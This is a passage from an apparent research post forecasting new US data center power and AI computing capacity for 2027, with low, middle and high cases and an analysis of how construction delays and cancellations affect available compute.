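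Recent forecasts of total demand have mostly been too low or have since been raised, even though individual projects were late. In June 2025, 451 Research expected data centers to need 58 GW from the American grid by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 11% higher. BloombergNEF's forecast of 118 GW is 52% above the one it made in December 2025. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) raised its range for 2030 by 60%. Only the 451 Research forecast has been compared with an outcome, and the two revised forecasts could still be wrong.

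A 2018 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, as described by Utility Dive, found that most of 12 western American utilities had overestimated growth in electricity demand in their mid-2000s forecasts. The 2008 recession probably explains part of the error. Those utilities were forecasting demand from whole regional economies, so their error rate doesn't apply to data centers. But a slump in AI spending could hit every developer at once, and slip rates from 2025 and 2026 can't reflect that risk because firms measured them during a boom.

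Developers' inexperience is another reason for doubt about the later years. According to Kostov, companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest American projects, totaling 87 GW. The median project on that list is 8.7 times as large as anything its developer has delivered. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned capacity, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faces new political risk after the midterm elections. Much of that capacity was unlikely to open anyway, so subtracting the 191 GW from a forecast that had already discounted early plans would be wrong.

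### A forecast for 2027, step by step

The following forecast covers the United States in 2027. It uses published figures where they exist and guesses where they don't.

Subtracting the 15 GW that should open in 2026 from SynMax's 35 GW of cleared sites leaves 20 GW under construction, including projects that slip from 2026 into 2027.

In the low case, half of the 20 GW opens during the year and the rest slips, as in SynMax's test. The share that opens is 60% in the middle case, which is Goldman Sachs's figure, and 72% in the high case, which is Goldman's historical figure.

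**Unseen projects.** In SynMax's test, unlisted projects added 5.3 GW, or 48%, to a list of 11 GW. The high case adds the same 48%. The low case adds 10%, because SynMax says it now watches more than 90% of American projects, and the middle case adds 30%. Unseen projects would include sites that cleared land after July 2026 and took only about a year to build.

The forecast treats the gigawatts as facility power and divides them by a PUE of 1.3 to get IT power. It then assumes three quarters of the IT power goes to AI, since ordinary cloud servers also need space.

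The middle case assumes computing capacity of 1.6 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Abilene's first two buildings have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in 206 MW of IT power, or 1.2 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI's projection for the first buildings at Shackelford, which will have newer chips, works out to 2.2 million per gigawatt.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction under way | 20 GW | 20 GW | 20 GW |
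| Part that opens in 2027 | 10 GW | 12 GW | 14.4 GW |
| Unseen projects | 2 GW | 6 GW | 9.6 GW |
| New facility power | 12 GW | 18 GW | 24 GW |
| New IT power | 9.2 GW | 13.8 GW | 18.5 GW |
| IT power for AI | 6.9 GW | 10.4 GW | 13.8 GW |
| New H100-equivalents | 8 million | 17 million | 30 million |

In one year, the middle case would add about two thirds of the combined IT power of all 96 AI data centers on Epoch AI's November list. That would be a very large increase, but not an implausible one.

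The high estimate is twice the low one for power, but nearly four times the low one for computing capacity, so the choice of chips adds almost as much uncertainty as construction does. The lowest and highest figures assume that every step goes badly or well, respectively. If the errors in power and chips are unrelated, a range of roughly 10 million to 25 million H100-equivalents is more sensible. Amazon's own chips could lower the total, since its New Carlisle site has only about 0.8 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

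Even the high case is a third below Goldman Sachs's 36.3 GW. Reaching that figure would require all 20 GW to open during the year, plus another 16 GW that SynMax hadn't seen on cleared land by July 2026. Goldman Sachs notes that high spending could shorten construction to as little as a year, which would let sites that broke ground in late 2026 open in time. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported that builders were still starting many projects. That makes the upper half of the range somewhat more likely than the lower half, but 36 GW still looks too high.

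### Late computers and lost computers

Forecasts of AI training often start from how much computing companies will have on a given date. A late data center and a cancelled one both lower that figure, but the cost over time is very different. Take a site with 1 GW of IT power and 1.6 million H100-equivalents that would have run for five years:

- Six months late: 1.6 million × 0.5 = 0.8 million H100-equivalent-years lost
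- Cancelled and never replaced: 1.6 million × 5 = 8 million H100-equivalent-years lost

The delay costs a tenth as much. It may cost less if the owner uses the time to install newer chips, but more if the chips are already losing value in a warehouse. A cancellation rarely costs the industry the full 8 million. The chips can go to another building, and another company may take over the site, as happened with most of what Microsoft gave up in 2025. The loss is permanent when nobody orders the chips, for example because a neocloud can't borrow the money.

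A delay that affects every site at once has a larger effect on any single date. If total computing capacity doubles every year, a further six-month delay everywhere would leave it this far along:

2^(−6 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.71

With a constant six-month delay, capacity would be 29% below the forecast at any given time but would still grow at the same rate. Growth would slow only if delays kept getting longer.

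A forecaster who extends a past trend shouldn't also subtract for the usual delays. The data centers behind the trend were late too, so the trend already reflects those delays. Only an increase in the average delay, say from six months to nine, would justify lowering the forecast, and then only to account for the extra three months.

Training the largest models depends more on a few very big sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its mid-2026 projections imply a slower pace, with the record doubling about every ten months, from 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.5 million at the developer QTS's Cedar Rapids site in November 2027.

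Two late sites wouldn't necessarily delay the record by much. Epoch AI expects Google's Goodnight site to reach 2 million in October 2027, a month before Cedar Rapids reaches 3.5 million. If both were six months late, Microsoft's site next to Stargate's Abilene campus would take the record in November with 1.5 million. Meta's Hyperion, if on time, would pass it in January 2028 with 3.7 million, less than two months after the original date for Cedar Rapids. But a shortage of chips or transformers could delay all of these sites together, and no other site would be ready to take their place.
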